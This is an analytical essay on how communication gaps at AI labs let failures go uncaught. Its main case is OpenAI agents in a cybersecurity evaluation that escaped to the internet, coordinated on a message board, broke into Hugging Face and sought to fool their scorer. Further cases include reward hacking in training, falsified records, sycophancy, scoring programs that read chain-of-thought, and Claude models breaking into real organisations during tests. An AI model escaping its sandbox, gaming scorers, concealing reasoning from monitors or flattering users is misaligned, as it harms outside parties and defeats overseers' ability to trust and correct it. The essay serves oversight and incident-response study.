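OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. The restart looks like a second misjudgement, because staff had closed the weaknesses they knew about and apparently thought that was enough. It is also the step where an overruled objection would be easiest to miss, because the report does not identify who chose to resume the tests instead of keeping them off during a longer investigation, or mention whether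 anyone objected.

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the intrusion itself, which ran from 11 to 13 July, so none of the three explanations fits it. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents' activity. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its breach, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had gone a week without knowing what its agents had done.

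These classifications depend on what OpenAI chose to publish, and internal records could change any of them.

| Step | Best classification | Record that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting in late May | Not passed on, perhaps because the team misjudged it | A message to the response leaders describing the board |
| Advice on 27 June | Misjudged | A note showing that staff saw the danger but wanted the test results |
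| Response on 5 July | Not passed on, and the remaining facts misjudged | Proof that the leaders had read the findings of 27 June |
| Restart on 7 July | Misjudged | An objection that a decision-maker dismissed |
| Intrusion, 11–13 July | Not detected | An alert that staff received at the time and ignored |

### Whether better communication would have prevented it

OpenAI accepts that weak escalation contributed to the incident. Its public summary says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, uses the weaker "could" instead of "should". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings.

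Better communication would probably have helped most in late May. In May and June, OpenAI trained the research model that later drove the intrusion, and agents running on it rebuilt the message board in July. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the model's training runs. If someone with authority over training had understood the May sighting, OpenAI could have corrected the behaviour before training strengthened it. By 5 July the model had already learned the behaviour, and better-informed leaders could at most have kept the evaluations switched off.

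When OpenAI discovered the administrator-level compromise, it closed the known weaknesses and restarted the tests. If its leaders had also known about the message board, they might simply have added one more fix. The information would have prevented the intrusion only if they had concluded from it that the agents would keep finding new ways out.

Training had rewarded the agents for breaking into systems to complete tasks. One task required an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another task called for a social media post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated this reinforcement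 as a possible cause of the incident, alongside the missed warnings.

OpenAI identified these cases when it reviewed old training records after the intrusion. Until someone read those records, there may have been no finding to pass on, and better communication between teams helps only when at least one of them has noticed the problem.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

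Some of this information was available beforehand. ExploitGym had warned that a fraction of the tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's own results could have shown which ones no model had solved. An evaluator who knew this and also knew that agents tended to attack their environment when the proper tools failed would have had good reason to expect trouble. The danger was clearer from the two facts together, as with the stalling and the airbags at GM. OpenAI has not explained whether any one person knew both.

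Monitoring would have reduced the need for anyone to make that connection. Before July, OpenAI ran its reasoning monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. The alert also might not have led anyone to stop the evaluation, because it would have gone to people on call, and people on call had let the same evaluation continue on 27 June.

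OpenAI also ran these evaluations without the safeguards it uses with customers. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's usual instructions and software setup reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," the social scientist Hannes Cools told AP News, in remarks reprinted by Governance Intelligence. OpenAI's staff made that decision knowingly but underestimated what it would allow.

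People disagree about how far OpenAI should have foreseen the incident. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, that models had advanced faster than the company expected, but that it could also improve some things internally. The same article reports that many security experts think basic controls would have prevented many such incidents. According to OpenAI's report, many separate research workloads shared a single Artifactory credential until early July, which supports the experts' view. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that other researchers doubt better security controls alone will be enough as agents become more capable.

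OpenAI had some notice that long-running agents might need extra safeguards. In February, as Fortune (2026) recalled after the incident, outside experts accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that its own rules required. OpenAI answered that the rules applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it said this model had not shown. The agents in July worked for days. The dispute concerned a different model, so it does not prove that anyone overrode a warning about ExploitGym, but it does show that the company had considered the question five months earlier. (Staff had also been warning about internal security for years, as Reuters reported.)

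On this evidence, better communication in late May would have had a reasonable chance of preventing the intrusion. By July, it could have done so only if someone had also decided to keep the tests off. Monitoring the evaluations looks more dependable because it does not rely on a busy researcher recognising a strange note, although someone would still have to act on an alarm.

### What outsiders could check

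OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days on its premises, spoke with nine researchers in some depth and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that there were roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

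The findings support the view that impossible tasks played a part in the attack. Within hours of finding one another, agents worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack's busiest period quickly took part.

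More than 50 agents found the July board within a few hours of its first message, while OpenAI's staff took weeks to connect a sighting in May with a compromise in July. An escalation process that relied on a weekly committee meeting could not have kept up with the agents once they had started.

Wijk and colleagues could say much less about what people at OpenAI knew. The agreed period began on 26 June, after the late-May sighting, and nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether safeguards worked, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and remedies. OpenAI's own account is therefore the main source on the missed signals.

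Even the account of the agents' side has gaps. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model gave them a misleading picture. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, mostly in small and obvious tests. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main research model, citing intellectual property.

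These reports leave out whom the May team told, why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue, and who approved the restart. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report also omitted the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues described the prompt, including an instruction to use only the intended security flaw, but did not determine how much the wording influenced the agents.

METR has called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour, and would also like experiments that remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. This work would test OpenAI's explanation of what training did, but finding out what managers knew requires emails, chat logs and interviews. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked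 it to preserve documents, so state officials may obtain some of those records.

### New rules for raising an alarm

In its August report, OpenAI promised to change how staff escalate model misbehaviour. It is writing *severity triggers*, a list of behaviours that staff must report and the response each one requires. The proposed triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. A rule like this would have required the team to report the May sighting even if it had not worked out why an agent's note mattered.

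The company also plans to specify which teams, including security and safety, must join the response to a misaligned model. If it had done so before July, someone who understood the agents' training might have been present while responders repaired Artifactory. The new protocol is also meant to settle who makes which decisions, including who may stop a test, who must approve its restart and who coordinates warnings to affected outsiders.

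Automated monitors now alert security and research staff, with the goal of notifying them within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. At any hour, the most severe alerts page someone who can end the experiment. If responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is therefore the default when staff are unsure, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a reason to stop the evaluation.

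A faster pause on 19 July might have prevented agents from reading 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its own security monitoring tool. The first alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. A pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets. But staff connected the alert with ExploitGym only later, so at 12:33 they might not have known which activity to pause. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt a given type of evaluation across the company.

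The 30-minute rule could also produce too many alarms. The August documents do not say how often monitors wrongly flag a run, but if they did so once in a million runs, a billion runs would produce 1,000 false alarms, and staff who spent half an hour on each would need 500 hours to clear them. People who receive that many may start to dismiss them quickly, which the rule is supposed to prevent.

OpenAI is adding these measures to an existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, that plan already lets employees, automated monitors and users flag an incident. If staff had that option in May, a reporting channel was not enough, because they also had to recognise that what they had seen should be reported.

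### The September disclosures

In early September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had been writing to another organisation's website. The researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

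Some people at OpenAI had probably known about the posts for a while. Fortune (2026) reported that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI web addresses looked at the wiki, and the researchers inferred that employees had noticed and shut the agents down. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known for weeks. If that is correct, the information reached the company's leadership and went no further. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but filling a neglected wiki with messages does not clearly count as either.

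On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one, models tried to hide mistakes during training. In another, agents used Artifactory to exchange requests and answers across separate training tasks. OpenAI also announced that any employee could flag a suspected case for its safety and alignment teams to review.

Those teams decide how much investigation each case needs. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI promised to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. A complex case takes longer, particularly when it involves another organisation, but the company may issue an early notice. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers disagree.

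These deadlines would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, which was complex and involved another company. They also depend on how reviewers classify a case, so a company under pressure could gain time by classifying a case as needing a larger investigation. Worried employees can appeal to senior leaders, but those leaders may have their own reasons to avoid bad publicity. Publishing how long each case took from the first employee report to disclosure would let outsiders check whether the process is getting faster.

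### The delay in telling Australia

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. More than three weeks earlier, an OpenAI team had seen other agents using the internet without permission, although the company has not shown that the two incidents were connected.

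OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach during the review of old agent runs that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to Australia's parliament. OpenAI did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 29 days later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay.

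Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, and had since learned that it was better to share partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also quotes him admitting that the response "was not good enough". On his account, staff had recognised the breach and chosen to wait, so a clearer internal reporting channel would not have fixed the problem. They misjudged how urgently Australia needed to know, or they gave priority to the company's wish to gather all the facts.

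The dates are also discouraging early evidence about OpenAI's reforms. On 26 August, when the company promised to clarify who should coordinate warnings to affected organisations, its security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks. Another 15 days passed before anyone emailed Services Australia. OpenAI already knew that this case involved an outside victim, so the time needed to put new rules into practice does not fully explain the delay.

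OpenAI emailed the warning to an Australian government address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. The prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials did not hear about it until nine days after it arrived. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI should also make sure such warnings go through the right channels and reach several parts of a government.

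The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now says it notifies affected parties immediately and sends them regular updates. The company is also checking its agents' activity as far back as November 2025, and by the time of the hearing it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving them. These disclosures are evidence that OpenAI has become more willing to tell outsiders what it finds, but weaker evidence that staff now catch dangerous behaviour in time, because a search of old records can uncover a breach months after the damage.

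Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. A legal deadline would therefore still depend on OpenAI's staff noticing an incident, but once they had, the company could no longer wait for a full explanation before telling the victim.

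## Model quality and training failures traced to gaps between teams

Poor communication between teams can also make a model worse even when no agent escapes. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several accounts of faults in how they trained, tested and served their models. These accounts are detailed enough to examine who knew the decisive fact and why it made no difference at the time.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

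On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

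OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before the release. Sets of test questions measured skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Experienced staff also talked to the model, an exercise OpenAI informally called a "vibe check". A small number of users then tried the update while OpenAI tracked their ratings and how they used it.

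The update did well on the test questions and in the user trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concern was its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these comments against the good results and launched the update because trial users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and one of the changes in the update was a new training reward based on the same kind of ratings. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, the reward teaches the model to agree, and the extra agreement then counts as an improvement in the trial. The expert testers instead applied OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, which discourage sycophancy.

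Other people at OpenAI might have recognised what the testers had sensed. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying how models mirror users and how users come to depend on them emotionally. But nobody had turned this research into a test that a model had to pass before release. OpenAI has not said whether the testers knew about the new reward, which was the most likely explanation for the change in tone.

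The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over the testers. The people who approved the launch had heard only that the model felt odd, not that it might encourage someone's worst ideas, so they seem to have misjudged a weak signal rather than overridden a clear warning. The researchers' knowledge could have made the signal clearer, but it had not reached the release process.

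Part of the cause was technical. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The engineers behind these changes could have talked every day and still missed this unless someone tested the combination for sycophancy.

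OpenAI added such tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems, including deception and personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. This gives testers' doubts more weight, but the promise doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to block a launch. With many testers, someone will dislike something about almost every model. OpenAI could record each tester's doubts before launch and check later how often they proved right.

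### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the decline to three faults in the systems that deliver the models' answers.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, which sent more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

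The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally put the wrong characters into an answer, such as Thai script in an English sentence. At about the same time, new code exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. This third fault could make a model discard the most likely next word. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It did not report what share of requests the second or third fault affected.

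About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each person makes many requests. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who made 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The actual requests were not independent, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so one user could get a run of poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing. The fault almost never affected customers who used Claude through Google's cloud service.

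The complaints therefore contradicted each other, and at first Anthropic could not tell them from normal variation in feedback. Users knew the answers had got worse but could not see the servers, and engineers had no clear way to connect a complaint with a particular change they had made. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately suspect that day's traffic change, which was otherwise standard.

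Reading the bad answers would have helped, but Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. This need-to-know rule protected users' privacy as intended, but it also kept evidence from the people trying to reproduce the faults. Loosening it would have sped up the diagnosis but reduced the privacy of people who had not complained. Anthropic instead promised tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy, and asked users to keep reporting bad answers.

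More access would not have solved everything. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The compiler bug was even harder to detect. It came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running, and a workaround that engineers had added for a related problem in December 2024 had also been hiding it. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, and did not know about the deeper bug. Apparently no other team knew either, so wider sharing could not have warned them. Anthropic's plan to test quality continuously on the systems that serve customers is a better remedy, since it does not require anyone to suspect a fault first.

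### Training code that exposed written reasoning

Some training faults have no effects that users would notice and report. One is letting the scoring program in reinforcement learning read the model's written reasoning, which monitors rely on. If the program gives lower scores to attempts in which the model admits to cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating but leave out the admission. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore try to hide the reasoning from the scoring program.

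Both companies have exposed models' reasoning to training by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that a fraction of the company's training runs accidentally trained on this reasoning. The error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which takes the figure from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

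Models train in *environments*, which combine tasks and tools with a scoring program. Suppose one team writes an environment for office work and uses the company's shared code to send each answer to the scoring program. The team may assume that the shared code removes the model's reasoning first, while the engineers who maintain that code may assume that each team decides what its scoring program receives. Both assumptions are reasonable, but if both are wrong, the scoring program receives the reasoning and neither group has a reason to check.

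Redwood Research similarly suspected that many groups were building environments in parallel, with nobody responsible for making sure they all avoided the mistake, but it labelled this wild speculation. Anthropic later confirmed part of this when it traced the leak to several misconfigurations in the code behind its environments and found other problems that had built up as the code grew messy. A reader's comment under Redwood Research's post quotes a passage that places the error in computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. This would fit a mistake that only some teams made, although a faulty template could produce the same pattern.

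In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its public report on that model's testing, to clarify that it was still not training on the model's reasoning. This may have been true of Opus 4.5, but engineers who read it would have had little reason to inspect their own environments before the company trained Opus 4.6. Some may also not have known that the rule mattered. Redwood Research attributes an earlier exposure, in Claude Opus 4, to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training at all.

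Anthropic had already found a separate error that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, and reported it in that model's system card. It still missed the error that affected 8% of episodes in the same model, so staff evidently did not follow the first discovery with a thorough enough search. Redwood Research argued that the first error should have led Anthropic to rework its development process.

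A simple inspection would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, a person who reads what the scoring program received in 100 random episodes has a 99.98% chance of seeing at least one example (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). If 0.01% do, the chance is only about 1%. Redwood Research pointed out that the person also has to know that the reasoning should not be there. It estimated that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of work, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks.

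Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake of letting scoring programs see a model's reasoning during training, and had heard that people there were working hard to prevent it. But when OpenAI later built a system to detect this automatically and ran it on past training, it found that some of its scoring programs had seen the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected program graded 1.5% of attempts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

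OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm. The program's scores barely changed when it could see the reasoning, and a measure of how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and wrote that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. It still worried that an effect too small for these measurements to detect could add up over a very large amount of training, for instance by teaching a model to stop mentioning a goal it had rarely mentioned before.

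Anthropic responded to its own error, and to wider problems with its environments, by freezing all changes to them for about a month from April 2026. It introduced a common specification, asked each environment's owners to test and repair it, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and misconfigurations. Flawed environments sometimes stayed in training even though the automated flags had reached the right people, because human reviewers wrongly dismissed them as false alarms.

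### Tests that were open to the internet

Anthropic hires outside firms, including the security company Irregular, to build some of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests and broken into the systems of three real organisations.

Anthropic believed that the tests had no internet connection and told the models so in its instructions. It said that neither it nor its contractor, Irregular, knew the connection was open, and attributed this to a misunderstanding between them. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular agreed that nobody had intended to allow access in these cases, but added that some realistic tests need controlled internet access. The two accounts do not establish whether the companies had different ideas about the set-up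 (a misunderstanding) or someone made a mistake in carrying out an agreed plan (a misconfiguration). Irregular has promised to document each test's set-up and agree it with customers, which suggests that the companies had left at least some of it unwritten.

Anthropic discovered the problem only because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. On 23 July it started searching its own test records, found signs of internet access and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July it had identified the three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, four days after stopping the tests. The delay would matter if Irregular was still running the same tests for other customers.

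Two other customers, OpenAI and Meta, also said that their models had reached the public internet during Irregular's tests, The Record reported. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by its evaluator for an incident involving one of its Muse Spark models, according to *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) by EDRM, a legal-technology organisation, which attached a caveat about the sourcing.

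These developers compete, and each could search only its own records. Irregular was better placed to notice that different companies' models were attacking the same real website. Its engineers had invented a company name for a test, and their usual check missed that the name matched an obscure web address. Irregular said such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in. Its logs were also full of attacks that the models were supposed to carry out, so ordinary monitoring tools also flagged legitimate activity.

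In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real system. Like GM with the state trooper's report, Anthropic had these transcripts on file but did not know what was in them. It generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished, and nobody acted on the four at the time. That spring the company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but it later admitted that its security effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outsiders ran.

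The models' behaviour contributed to the incidents, along with the open internet connection. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed parts of Claude Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that it was not in a simulation, its behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Cutting the tests off from the internet would have prevented the break-ins, but Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed how badly the model could behave.

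The first search had also missed an incident. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, about six months before the July review. This was the first known break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed, and to monitor the test as it runs. It also asks them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of saying that it has no access. The new instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open, whereas the old wording would give the model a false belief about its environment.

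### How the cases compare

| Case | Missing fact | Who held it | Barrier | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | The combined changes made the model sycophantic | Researchers knew the general risk, and some testers sensed a change | No release test for sycophancy, and good user ratings outweighed the testers' unease | Sycophancy tests, and power to block a launch on qualitative evidence |
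| Claude's three faults | Changes to the serving systems were spoiling answers | Users saw the symptoms, and engineers knew about the changes | Contradictory complaints, weak tests and limits on reading conversations | Continuous tests on live systems and better tools for studying complaints |
| Exposed reasoning | Some scoring programs could read the reasoning | Apparently nobody, though training records contained the evidence | Many environments, and probably no one responsible for checking them all | Common specification and new reviews at Anthropic, automatic detection at OpenAI |
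| Open internet connection | Test machines could reach real systems | Nobody at first, though transcripts and logs contained the evidence | An unchecked assumption about the set-up, and few reviews of transcripts | Check isolation before each test and monitor it live |

Only the GPT-4o testers are known to have raised a doubt with the people making the decision. A better reporting channel would have helped little with the exposed reasoning or the open connections, because no employee is known to have recognised either problem. Someone had to check the records without waiting for a warning. Anthropic could have assigned one person to do this for its training environments, but for its outside tests it needed to agree with Irregular on which of them would check the connection.

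### Which failures companies publish

Companies choose which post-mortems to release, so these cases cannot show how common each kind of failure is. Users had already noticed the sycophantic update and Claude's poor answers, so it would have been hard for the companies to say nothing. The exposed reasoning was a failure that outsiders could not see, which made it easier to keep private. Redwood Research thanked both companies for reporting it.

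Companies also choose how to describe a failure. In a status notice on 9 September 2025, reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. Eight days later, it disclosed that the share had peaked at 16%. Irregular traced its problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic described a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The companies may be counting differently, and The Record noted that Irregular did not give a total number of incidents.

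None of these accounts describes an executive who understood a danger and went ahead. That could mean overridden warnings are rare, or that companies rarely publish accounts of them.

Outside reviewers can correct some of this if the company lets them publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, assesses part of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. However, they worked only from Anthropic's own report.

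METR has since obtained better terms. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications and may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Anthropic has also allowed employees to share confidential information with METR for its investigation of the internet incidents. However, Anthropic may ask METR to remove legally privileged communication, so METR might still be unable to publish what managers knew about an incident if they discussed it mainly with the company's lawyers.

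## Whether warnings that reach decision-makers change decisions

Sceptics of better communication think that most serious warnings already reach executives, who weigh them against a deadline or a customer's wishes and go ahead. If they are right, a faster reporting channel would only bring executives the bad news sooner. AI companies' own post-mortems are little help in testing this view. The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a better first case, because a presidential commission questioned the people who took part in the decision.

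### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, joined a conference call with NASA managers. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber and slow it in closing the gap, letting hot gas escape. The rings had been at about 53°F (12°C) for the coldest previous launch, after which the engineer Roger Boisjoly found soot that had blown past one of them. The engineers expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) the next morning. Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

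Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, replied that the evidence did not support a temperature limit, because gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" he asked. His colleague George Hardy said the advice appalled him but that he would not launch against it.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague repeated their case against launching. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend launching, without giving the engineers a vote. When Thiokol returned to the call with its new advice, a NASA manager asked whether anyone had a different view, and nobody spoke. The next day a joint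 leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Normally a contractor had to show NASA that its hardware was ready to fly. Boisjoly and Lund both told the commission that on this call they had to prove the boosters were *not* ready, and could not do it. Nobody knew how the joint would behave at 29°F. If NASA had required proof of safety, that ignorance would have kept the shuttle on the ground. Because it required proof of danger, the same ignorance let the launch go ahead. (OpenAI's on-call staff apparently also wanted proof of danger when they let the ExploitGym evaluation continue in June 2026.)

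The engineers understated their evidence by concentrating on launches that had damaged the rings. The commission counted damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged launches would include the four coldest would be 35 in 10,626, or about 0.3%. Nobody on the call presented the comparison between colder and warmer launches, so the managers received a clear recommendation without the best argument for it.

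### Two explanations of the same call

The Rogers Commission concluded in June 1986 that Thiokol's managers had overridden their engineers' warning about the Challenger launch, reversing their position at NASA's urging to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the engineers' objections, and thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

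Diane Vaughan, who also described structural secrecy, rejected the idea that managers knowingly gambled. After O-ring damage was first seen in 1981, engineers at Thiokol and NASA analysed each recurrence, found that a margin of safety remained, and accepted a little more damage as normal, a process she called the *normalisation of deviance*. Thiokol's engineers had helped write those analyses, so their sudden request for a temperature limit seemed to contradict their own work. NASA also expected numbers, but Boisjoly had photographs of soot and a judgement he could not quantify. Vaughan thought Mulloy was following the rules even when he did not report the dispute to his superiors, because Thiokol and NASA had settled it at their own level.

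Schedule and financial pressures matter in both explanations. In the Commission's account, they gave managers a reason to dismiss a warning. Vaughan argues that years of that pressure had already shaped what everyone at NASA and Thiokol counted as enough evidence, so managers could sincerely believe they were being careful.

NASA's later history gives some support to Vaughan's explanation. NASA created a new safety office after 1986, but in 2003 it lost Columbia after years of accepting that foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle. Her explanation fits Thiokol's half-hour discussion less well, because Mason asked Lund to apply a different standard from the one Lund had applied earlier that evening, even though no new evidence had arrived.

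### Warnings at OpenAI

Months before the Hugging Face intrusion, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The New York Times reported this exchange in an investigation that The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

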